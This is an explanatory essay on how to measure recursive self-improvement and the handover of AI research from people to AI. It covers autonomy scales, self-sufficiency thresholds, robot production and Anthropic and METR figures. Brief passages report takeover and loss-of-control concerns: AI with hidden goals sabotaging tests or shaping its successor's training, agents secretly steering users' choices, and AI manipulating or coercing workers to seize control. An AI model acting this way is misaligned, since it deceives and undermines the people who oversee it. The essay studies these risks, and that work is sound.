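Replacing people with machines doesn't necessarily remove a delay. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster where automation cut the average time to return a faulty server to use from about 55 hours to 5, but repair speed still depended mainly on when outside companies could service the chips. A chip factory takes years to build partly because its machines are hard to make, and robots working at human speed would not finish it any sooner. Davidson and colleagues expect the lags to shorten as AI improves the technology,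 which is different from taking over the workers' jobs.

Dependence on people matters more for control. The technicians could stop Larkfield's AI at once by cutting the power. Refusing to come to work would give them little leverage over a software explosion that took months, since at least half the servers would probably still be running a year later. Workers who make chips would have even less influence over a company that already had all the chips it needed. They would have much more in a bumpy or gradual scenario, where progress depends on new hardware from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

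### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a "self-sufficient" AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Larkfield fails this test even if its AI is brilliant. The AI would have to repair power lines and buildings to keep running. At first it could run more copies by writing more efficient software, but later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build new power stations.

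Cotra's test measures only whether AI depends on people, not whether it improves, so it is not quite a definition of RSI. An AI population that copied itself forever without improving would pass. She expects such a population to improve very quickly, but leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold low. An AI that improved a thousandfold would still fail if people maintained its chips. The test therefore complements a measure of progress but can't replace one.

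The test also measures what people have built. An AI might be able to run every power station, but if its owners had left that work to people, it might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra thinks this is an advantage of the test, because she expects companies to automate the supply chain within about two years of being able to. That expectation is debatable. If it is wrong, AI could have the necessary skills long before it became self-sufficient.

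In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra applies three thresholds to both AI research and AI production. She counts chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers, and power plants as part of AI production.

- Production adequacy means that machines alone could produce something, however slowly.
- Production parity means that losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people.
- Production supremacy means that removing the people would raise output.

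Cotra says no major industry has reached even adequacy. Farms have tractors and harvesters but would produce nothing without people. Adequacy in AI production is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. Machines that made one chip a week without people would be adequate, but the AI population would shrink if its chips failed faster than that. At supremacy, people would be useless in practically any contest with a measurable physical result, from mining ore to launching rockets, and Cotra thinks AI could then trivially take over the world if it wanted to.

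She doesn't think people are safe until then, because an AI that still needed people for physical tasks might take control by manipulating or coercing them. Coercing tens of millions of workers would be very hard, but an AI that needed only a few hundred might find enough volunteers.

### Cotra and Lee on robots and know-how

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

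Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the robots' AI limits them more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which have to sense how hard they are gripping. He worries even more about upkeep, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week can't replace a person who can work for decades. He mentions a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago but are still not everywhere, and he suspects this is because of reliability, repairs and thin profit margins.

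Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first answer is persuasive if the experts leave gradually and teach their replacements, but not if an AI loses them suddenly, before it has learned their jobs. Trial and error would use up materials and time while the existing chips were failing.

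It is also unclear how strong the incentive to automate factories is. Lee doubts that a factory would run dramatically faster without its staff. If it didn't, automation would save little besides wages. Cotra replies that the world needs many more factories, and Clara Collier, who interviewed both, points out that the United States lacks people trained to run them. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he thinks the shortage may be of expertise that is hard to transfer, which robots would also lack.

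Cotra and Lee agree more closely on a weaker milestone, in which people do only physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces while AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Because these workers would no longer direct or approve anything, the arrangement would meet the no-human-research definition but not the no-human-labour one. Cotra imagines that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He argues that small, awkward jobs are scattered across the whole economy, and if a mine in Chile has one task that its robots can't do, somebody has to be there to do it.

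Nobody has counted how many people AI depends on now, but Cotra guesses tens of millions. Very few of them work in data centres. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found an AI data centre usually employs 15 to 300 people. Meta expects its huge Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 1,000 permanent jobs, after 7,500 during construction. Replacing all data centre technicians would therefore remove only a small part of AI's dependence on people.

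### Robots in data centres and factories

Even that small part is proving difficult. Meta has tested two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with Meta workers. The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that switches servers off and on, and other machines that push loose components back into place. It has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Helen Oleynikova, who heads Exclaim Robotics, sees "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

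One Meta worker estimated that a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles. That would fit the pattern Lee expects, in which machines do most of a job and a person does the awkward parts that remain. These trials are weak evidence about what robots will do in ten years, but they show that in August 2026 one of the richest AI companies still relied on people for routine upkeep. Meta was also launching programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

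If a good enough robot appeared, manufacturing it in large numbers would take several years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which couldn't do much useful work. A new robot factory takes 6 to 12 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of precision gears for the joints would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year until gear makers expanded. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

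Cotra's scenario needs millions of robots, which the world could have by the early 2030s on these figures. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to that many cheap, repairable machines. If output reached 3 million a year in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2035 and a billion in 2038. Annual doubling is within the range that Denain and Rivière derive for established kinds of robot from wartime industries and other surges in demand, though few industries have sustained it for that long. Their estimates assume that people run the expansion, so robots that helped to build other robots could speed it up. At that rate of doubling, Cotra's ten years are just enough for Lee's 100 million robots but not for a billion. The calculation also assumes that a capable and durable robot exists at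 the end of 2027, and Lee doubts that anyone is close to building one.

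## 2026: scales for how far people have left AI research

In her April 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, and she expects AI to reach all three in research first. AI reaches adequacy in research when it could make some progress alone, parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed progress up. Chess is already past supremacy. A person using a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by always playing the moves their own program recommends.

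Cotra had already used a simpler test for what she called the full automation of AI research. The leading AI company's research counts as fully automated if the company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. Cotra admits that the figure is arbitrary, but she argues that people who expect powerful AI within a few years need to define "powerful AI" exactly, because a different definition can easily double or triple their forecast.

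The test resembles the no-human-research definition in that managers and data centre technicians can keep their jobs. But it is looser, because a company could pass while its researchers still raised progress by almost a third above what the AI would achieve alone. A company in a race would be unlikely to dismiss those researchers.

### Credit for progress and the ability to replace people

Suppose a company's researchers would make 1 unit of progress a month without AI, but make 2 with it. The AI alone would make 0.05, because it soon gets stuck.

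This company would lose 50 per cent of its progress without the AI and 97.5 per cent without the people. So AI has doubled the pace of research but is still far from parity. Working alone, it would have to make more than 1 unit of progress to reach parity, more than 1.5 to pass the 25 per cent test, and more than 2 to reach supremacy.

The two losses come to 147.5 per cent, which looks like a mistake but isn't. If H is what the people make alone, A what the AI makes alone and T what they make together, then

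loss without the AI + loss without the people = (1 − H/T) + (1 − A/T) = 2 − (H + A)/T

The two losses add up to 100 per cent only when T = H + A, for example if the people and the AI worked on separate problems and never helped each other. In the example they help each other a great deal, so both losses include much of the same output and the sum is more than 100 per cent. The same is true of Cotra's farms, which would produce nothing without people and would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their yields without machines. The sum can also be less than 100 per cent. If the people and the AI could each make 1 unit alone but only 1.5 together, because they kept finding the same things, losing either would reduce output by only a third.

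This is a problem for the majority definition. Suppose AI writes 90 per cent of the code at the company in the first example. Somebody could credit AI with 90 per cent of the research because it writes that share of the code, or with 50 per cent because progress would halve without it. But the second rule also gives people 97.5 per cent of the credit, so the two shares add up to 147.5 per cent.

The Shapley value is economists' standard way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what each side adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second. The AI adds 0.05 units if it arrives first and 1 unit if it arrives after the people, so its average is 0.525 out of 2 units, or about 26 per cent. By this rule, AI gets more than half the credit exactly when A is greater than H, which is Cotra's parity. The majority definition can therefore be fairly demanding, but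 only when credit is counted this way. The company passed it long ago if the count is of code.

### An experiment that no company will run

Cotra's thresholds describe what would happen if people left, and no company is going to remove its researchers to test them. Cotra thinks adequacy will be especially hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. In April she believed AI had not reached adequacy. She expected that agents left alone would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed the threshold.

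Cotra's guess about timing also shows that the test needs a time limit. During the first week, progress might look almost normal because the agents would be finishing experiments that people had planned. After three months, it might be zero. But she also considers that tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

Another difficulty with the 25 per cent test is that better AI also makes the whole company faster. Suppose the AI improves until it could make 1.6 units alone. That would have been enough to pass when people and AI together made 2. But if the same improvement lets them make 5 together, losing the people would cut output by 68 per cent, and the company would still be far from passing. Research could keep getting much faster for a long time while the people stayed valuable. Parity doesn't have this problem, because it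 compares the AI alone with the people alone.

But a company could also reach parity partly because its people had become less productive without AI. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months. If the researchers in the example got out of practice, or could no longer follow a codebase that AI had written, they might make only 0.5 units without AI. Parity would then require just over 0.5 units from the AI instead of just over 1.

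AI could reach supremacy because people are slow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Research would not necessarily go five times as fast without people, since one agent can work while another waits. But if waiting for people slows research more than their decisions improve it, removing them raises output even if they have better judgement than the AI. Cotra's supremacy is about output, so reaching it would not show that AI had become the better researcher.

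Cotra expected AI research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, though she calls her dates guesses. She thought the last step would be short because AI at parity would amount to millions of researchers instead of thousands. Duplicated work and scarce chips could make that step longer.

### Rating the work task by task

Other scales rate what AI does now instead of imagining that people are dismissed. One of them, which Anthropic has used to report on its own research, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the work.

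*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, uses a similar scale from L1 to L5. Nine of the model's main contributors each rated 11 kinds of research and development work. At L4, AI plans and carries out work towards objectives that people set, and at L5 it also finds the objectives. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5, and the team placed no task above L4. These are the opinions of nine people about their own project, but they fit the usual view that choosing what to study is the last part of research people will hand over to AI.

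Research done entirely without people can still be worthless, so a high rating does not show how good the work is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which rates autonomy on its own scale from 0 to 5, points out that a system at level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 produces trivial or wrong results. It recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and the importance of the findings.

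Averaging task ratings also doesn't show how far AI has replaced people. If AI does ten of the 11 tasks perfectly and can't do the last one at all, it might make no progress without people. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an average can also hide lines of research that AI leads throughout. Suppose Larkfield has ten lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 20 of the 100 tasks. Those could be two tasks in every line, so people take part in every line, or all the tasks in two lines, so AI runs those two from beginning to end. The company's average is 20 per cent either way. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each kind of task separately and to flag every line that AI leads throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that anyone who describes RSI as autonomous should specify where people are involved as well as how much.

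### Doing, reviewing and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the process of companies giving AI research to AI agents. They divide the work into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making includes setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run or weaker oversight of the agents. Handoff is complete when AI has both the ability and the authority to do all three and no person is involved.

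This scale differs from Cotra's in its condition about authority. A careful company could have AI well past supremacy but keep people in charge of every large decision, so its Handoff would be incomplete. A reckless company could complete its Handoff by dismissing its researchers and giving full authority to barely adequate AI, though its research would then nearly stop.

Pistillo and colleagues chose this measure because they worry about losing control of AI. An AI with hidden goals could use its position to shape its successor's training or sabotage the tests. They say explicitly that this danger doesn't depend on reaching RSI or an intelligence explosion. Cotra's thresholds would be a poor warning of it, since a company can hand over authority whatever the AI's level of ability.

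How often Larkfield's three people use their Friday veto is ambiguous evidence of whether they still make the decisions, because people who never object may be inattentive or may have an AI that makes good proposals. To settle the case, Pistillo and colleagues also suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the people override. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If the three approve most of the flawed proposals, they have effectively given up the decisions.

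There is some evidence that this could happen. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Those people may have been less expert than a company's chief scientist, and less would have been at stake. Results from planted flaws would probably make human review look better than it is, because people who suspect a test pay more attention.

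### Which parts of the process AI can change

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves, which can be its behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator that judges its work, or AI research itself. It also sorts them by who checks the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test or a proof checker evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide about deployment. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes.

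Nearly all the papers belong in the middle group, and some of the field moved back into it from the closed group. Early systems often tried to correct their reasoning using only their own criticism, which could make the answers worse. Almost every new system in the survey relies on an outside check instead. Chen and colleagues describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable, so moving up a scale of autonomy is not always progress.

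The survey is much better evidence about published research than about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish only some of what they do. Only 139 of the papers are about AI that does research. Many of the others are about a model revising its answers or training on its own output, which may never help build another model.

The survey by Chen and colleagues gave Salvaggio the idea that a loop replaces human judgement with some signal. The same idea leads Chen and colleagues to an unusual definition of RSI. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that change their own standard of improvement as well as themselves. Improvement against a fixed outside standard is only "bounded self-refinement". If everyone at Larkfield resigned and the AI kept improving its scores on tests that people had written, the loop would be closed, but this would still be bounded self-refinement.

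That seems too strict as a condition for an intelligence explosion, because an AI could become far better at mathematics with a proof checker that never changed. It is more convincing as a claim about how long the process can last. Once a model gets full marks, a fixed test can't show which of two new versions is better, so somebody has to write a harder one. Chen and colleagues admit that their scheme takes the goal as given and can't record whether it is still the right goal. Deciding that is one of the main things people at AI companies still do.

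*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others, ranks AI by which parts of its own improvement it directs. CNA describes the scale's five stages in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At first, the AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. Next, it chooses how to improve. In later stages, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the fifth stage, it keeps refining the methods AI uses to improve. The gains have to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer doesn't qualify.

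The scale has no last day of human work, although the paper's title suggests one. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover and that there may never be an obvious last model built by people. According to the paper, progress is also likely to differ between fields, with a fairly clear path in software and a harder one in robotics, and RSI may need human supervision to make sure that each round brings a real gain. An AI could therefore direct all its own improvement in coding while engineers designed every step of its robotics training.

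In their October 2026 RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues also give a taxonomy of activities relevant to RSI. They report that AI writes most new code at several frontier companies, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The second finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies can keep their most advanced systems secret.

### A closed loop with people inside it

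Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences measures something else again. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the company as one system, which may include people, and works out whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to larger gains later or fades away. The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the one for a disease:

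R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing in the company got in the way. Operational closure, Burtsev's term for χ, is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, review and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

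Operational closure can be high in a company full of people, as long as they evaluate AI's ideas well and quickly put the good ones to use. If the AI's ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model, closure can be low even in a company with no people. This sense of "closed" is nearly the opposite of the one in the survey by Chen and colleagues, where a loop closes only when human review ends.

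People may raise χ by catching bad ideas, but they may also lengthen τ, the time it takes for an improvement to return as a better system. When research is otherwise very fast, an extra gain grows at a rate of about ln R / τ. The table assumes that a is 1.5 and σ is 1, and compares a company that keeps its reviewers, who add a month to each cycle, with two versions of a company that has dismissed them.

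| | χ | R | Cycle | Growth of an extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stay | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 months | 4.7% a month |
| Reviewers leave, AI checks less well | 0.7 | 1.05 | 3 months | 1.6% a month |
| Reviewers leave, AI checks equally well | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 months | 6.3% a month |

The figures are invented, but they show that a small difference in checking quality can outweigh a month's delay. The company without people has much weaker feedback if AI checks its work only slightly worse than people do, but human reviewers only slow things down if AI checks equally well.

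Burtsev also shows that looking at only one company can be misleading. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements, so neither could keep up an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1. Ideas travel between companies through published work, shared software and hiring. Hiring presumably matters less once there are no researchers to hire, so complete human exit might weaken the feedback between companies even while strengthening it inside each one.

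Nobody has measured χ or the other quantities well enough to calculate R for a real company, and Burtsev presents the scenarios as demonstrations of the model, not forecasts. For now, the model is most useful for showing that rapid progress doesn't prove there is a self-amplifying loop. A company can also improve quickly by hiring more people or buying more chips, and the growth rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

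The scales give quite different answers about whether people can still be at work at the highest level.

| Scale | What it measures | Highest level or threshold | Can people still be at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's thresholds | Progress lost or gained if people left | Supremacy | Yes, but they reduce output |
| Automation levels | How independently AI does each task | AL5 | Yes, on other tasks |
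| Pistillo and colleagues | AI's ability and authority to do, review and decide | Complete Handoff | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Who checks each improvement | Closed loop | Yes, but not as reviewers |
| *The Last AI Built by Humans* | Which parts of its improvement AI directs | Stage 5 | Yes, as supervisors |
| Burtsev | Strength of the feedback | R above 1 | Yes |

### What the term should require

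Helen Toner, who directs the Georgetown centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, doesn't think using AI tools in AI research is enough to count as RSI. In TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI*, she says the classic definition is "really that there are no humans needed". She compares the present to programmers' move from machine language to assembly language and then to compiled languages. Each step took them further from the workings of the computer, but in some intuitive sense a person was still in charge. This is a good reason to define RSI strictly. If the term covered every case in which people hand over the details but keep directing the work, it would already apply to compilers and wouldn't describe anything new.

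However, people can disagree about what "needed" means. At Cotra's adequacy threshold, AI can make some progress without people, but it needs them to progress at anything near the usual speed. Toner refers to Cotra's thresholds in the article without choosing one. The classic texts are also less strict than she suggests, since Good and Yudkowsky both sometimes gave people a role in the process.

Anthropic's definition requires an AI able to build its successor fully autonomously. The best reason for this requirement is control. If AI can build its successor without help, any flaw in its goals could pass to the next model and grow worse, and the people who might have noticed would no longer have to take part. The pace would also depend on computing power rather than how fast people work. Journalists have not always kept the requirement of full autonomy. Scientific American describes Anthropic's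 RSI as needing only "little human input", a description that a company with a few busy researchers would also meet.

Anthropic's own account contains the main objection to drawing the line there. It describes three possible futures, and RSI occurs only in the last. In the second, people still set directions and judge results, but efficiency gains compound until a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thought in June that the world was probably heading for this future. It also argues that progress could keep compounding even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because most advances come from many small improvements rather than rare great ideas. If that is right, the definition excludes a feedback loop that could change the world before RSI occurs.

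Researchers at Google DeepMind use a definition that would include this loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes RSI as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better AI that can help still more. Full autonomy isn't part of the definition, but it makes an explosive transition to superintelligence more likely. The word "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. AI can improve AI through better code and designs, better data, or dividing work among many agents, and any of these can begin while people are still involved.

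This approach lets people name the process while it is still gaining strength, but it also includes very weak loops, as Toner's example of compilers shows. Burtsev's threshold would help with this problem, but nobody can measure it.

The leaders and publications of these companies don't always mean the same thing by RSI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an interviewer that progress is "a continuum" but that RSI as people describe it would be a further acceleration, which Google hadn't reached. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules equated RSI with fully automated research. Yet DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in 2026 OpenAI described "early signs" of RSI in existing systems. Pistillo and colleagues also quote OpenAI as allowing for RSI "even while people remain involved".

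In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's research laboratory FAIR accept the strict meaning of self-improvement but reject it as a goal. They argue that companies should build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, which they call co-improvement. They want new tests of how well AI collaborates, and training to improve the scores, because AI got better at coding when companies worked on that and might get better at collaborating in the same way.

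They expect co-improvement to be both faster and safer than trying to remove people. They argue that it would be faster because people and AI are good at different things, so a team with both kinds of skill should find the next advance sooner than AI alone. They also argue that the great advances in AI came from long human searches with many dead ends, such as the one that led to combining ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, with AlexNet, the neural network that showed what such data could do. On safety, they argue that people who take part at every step can steer the research, whereas an AI that pursues "better AI" alone may have been given the wrong definition of "better".

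The argument about speed holds until AI reaches what Cotra calls supremacy. Before then, people and AI together are faster than AI alone, so a company that removed its people would fall behind. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people by a large margin at every measurable task, and eventually to be able to improve itself. People would then be like the reviewers in the last row of the Burtsev example, who add a month and improve nothing. Weston and Foerster still want people to be a necessary part of every kind of decision. By then only the argument about safety would support that, and a company that kept its people would be slower than a rival that didn't.

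## June to December 2026: what company records and outside assessments show

Most AI research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders have had to rely on public tests and the companies' own remarks to judge how much of it AI does. In June 2026 Anthropic published some of its internal records, and in the autumn it let METR's researchers see many more. People often quote the resulting figures side by side, although one is a count of lines of code, another is a rating of tasks and a third is a measure of test scores over time.

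### Code, and how much of it people still write

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote the fifth not attributed to Claude, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, which is hard to believe. Anthropic says that this fifth includes auto-generated files and some of Claude's code that its records miss. But even if Claude's true share were 95 per cent, people would still be writing 40 per cent as much code as they used to, so a high AI share doesn't mean that people have given up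 nearly all of their coding.

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 people from its research teams, asking how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought hard about the question.

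Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the answer, taken literally, would mean Anthropic could do equally well without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers used much weaker models, but METR (2026) reported in February that its newer trial data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the trial will understate the gain. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken. METR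 believed that AI's effect on developers' speed had improved over the previous year, but it could not say by how much.

### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to get from the code count to a figure for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else. Kwa's simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas formula:

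research output per person = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With 8 times the code and the same amount of other work, each researcher produces 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much. Research also needs computing power, which AI agents do not supply. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, research moves 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times as fast.

The formula would be too generous if more code couldn't replace thinking. Kwa addresses this by supposing that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could then only move their coding hours to other work. That would double the other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. They actually merged 8 times as much, so either the extra code can replace some of the other work or a lot of it is wasted.

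Kwa mostly believes the first and estimates a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, but the second is hard to rule out. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, which would reduce the gain from 2.8 times to 2.1. Only ten developers supplied usable data, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagrees with Kwa, suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may be worth very little. The real increase in code would then be about 2.5 times, and the gain in research only 1.6 times.

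Anthropic's examples suggest that some of the new code is useful without being research. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done this work without Claude, but it may not have brought the next model any closer.

All this code also has to pass review, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed all of those bugs, so Claude can evidently add to human review. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bugs that people catch Claude would miss, so the finding doesn't show whether Claude could replace human review.

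### Choosing the next step

Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it for the fastest version that still passes the checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

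In the study of weak models supervising strong ones, the agents had more freedom because they designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves with correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which are the ones Anthropic would want to improve.

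Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude only the work up to that point and asked it to suggest a next step. A second Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. The model's choice was rated better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

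A choice already known to be poor is fairly easy to beat. In another 127 moments, the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work, more than about 68 per cent of researchers' moves would have to be weak for letting Claude make every decision to help more often than it hurt. That seems unlikely at a leading laboratory. Claude would be more useful as a second opinion when a researcher suspects that something has gone wrong.

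### How much of the work Claude leads

In June, Epoch AI proposed the AL0 to AL5 scale that Anthropic uses, along with a list of more than 60 research tasks to rate. At AL1, AI is useful for looking things up or polishing a report. At AL2, it speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything.

In September, Anthropic reported how its own research and development rated on this scale. Claude led 26 per cent of the work (AL4) and was at least a collaborator (AL3) in over 90 per cent, but did none of it fully autonomously. So at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

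These figures come closer than the code count to measuring how far people have left AI development, but the share of tasks AI leads depends on how someone divides up the work. Suppose AI leads five tasks out of ten. If a researcher splits one of the other five into three parts, AI leads five out of 12, and its share falls from 50 to 42 per cent although it is doing the same work. Epoch AI deliberately made finer divisions around tasks that need taste, because people disagree most about those. It also warns that AI might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

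Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The first date at least extends a trend Anthropic has observed, but the second is much more speculative because none of the work had reached AL5, so there was no trend at that level to extend.

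### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 key staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on confidential evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

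These numbers describe speed. They cover everything that makes models better, whoever or whatever was responsible.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, with the public models alone, somebody could still argue that Mythos was a single big step and the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but a jump combined with faster growth is possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this also fitted quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper trend may continue, unlike a one-time jump.

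METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appear to have caused an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, and reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. So a new kind of model can double the pace of progress, whether people or AI invented it.

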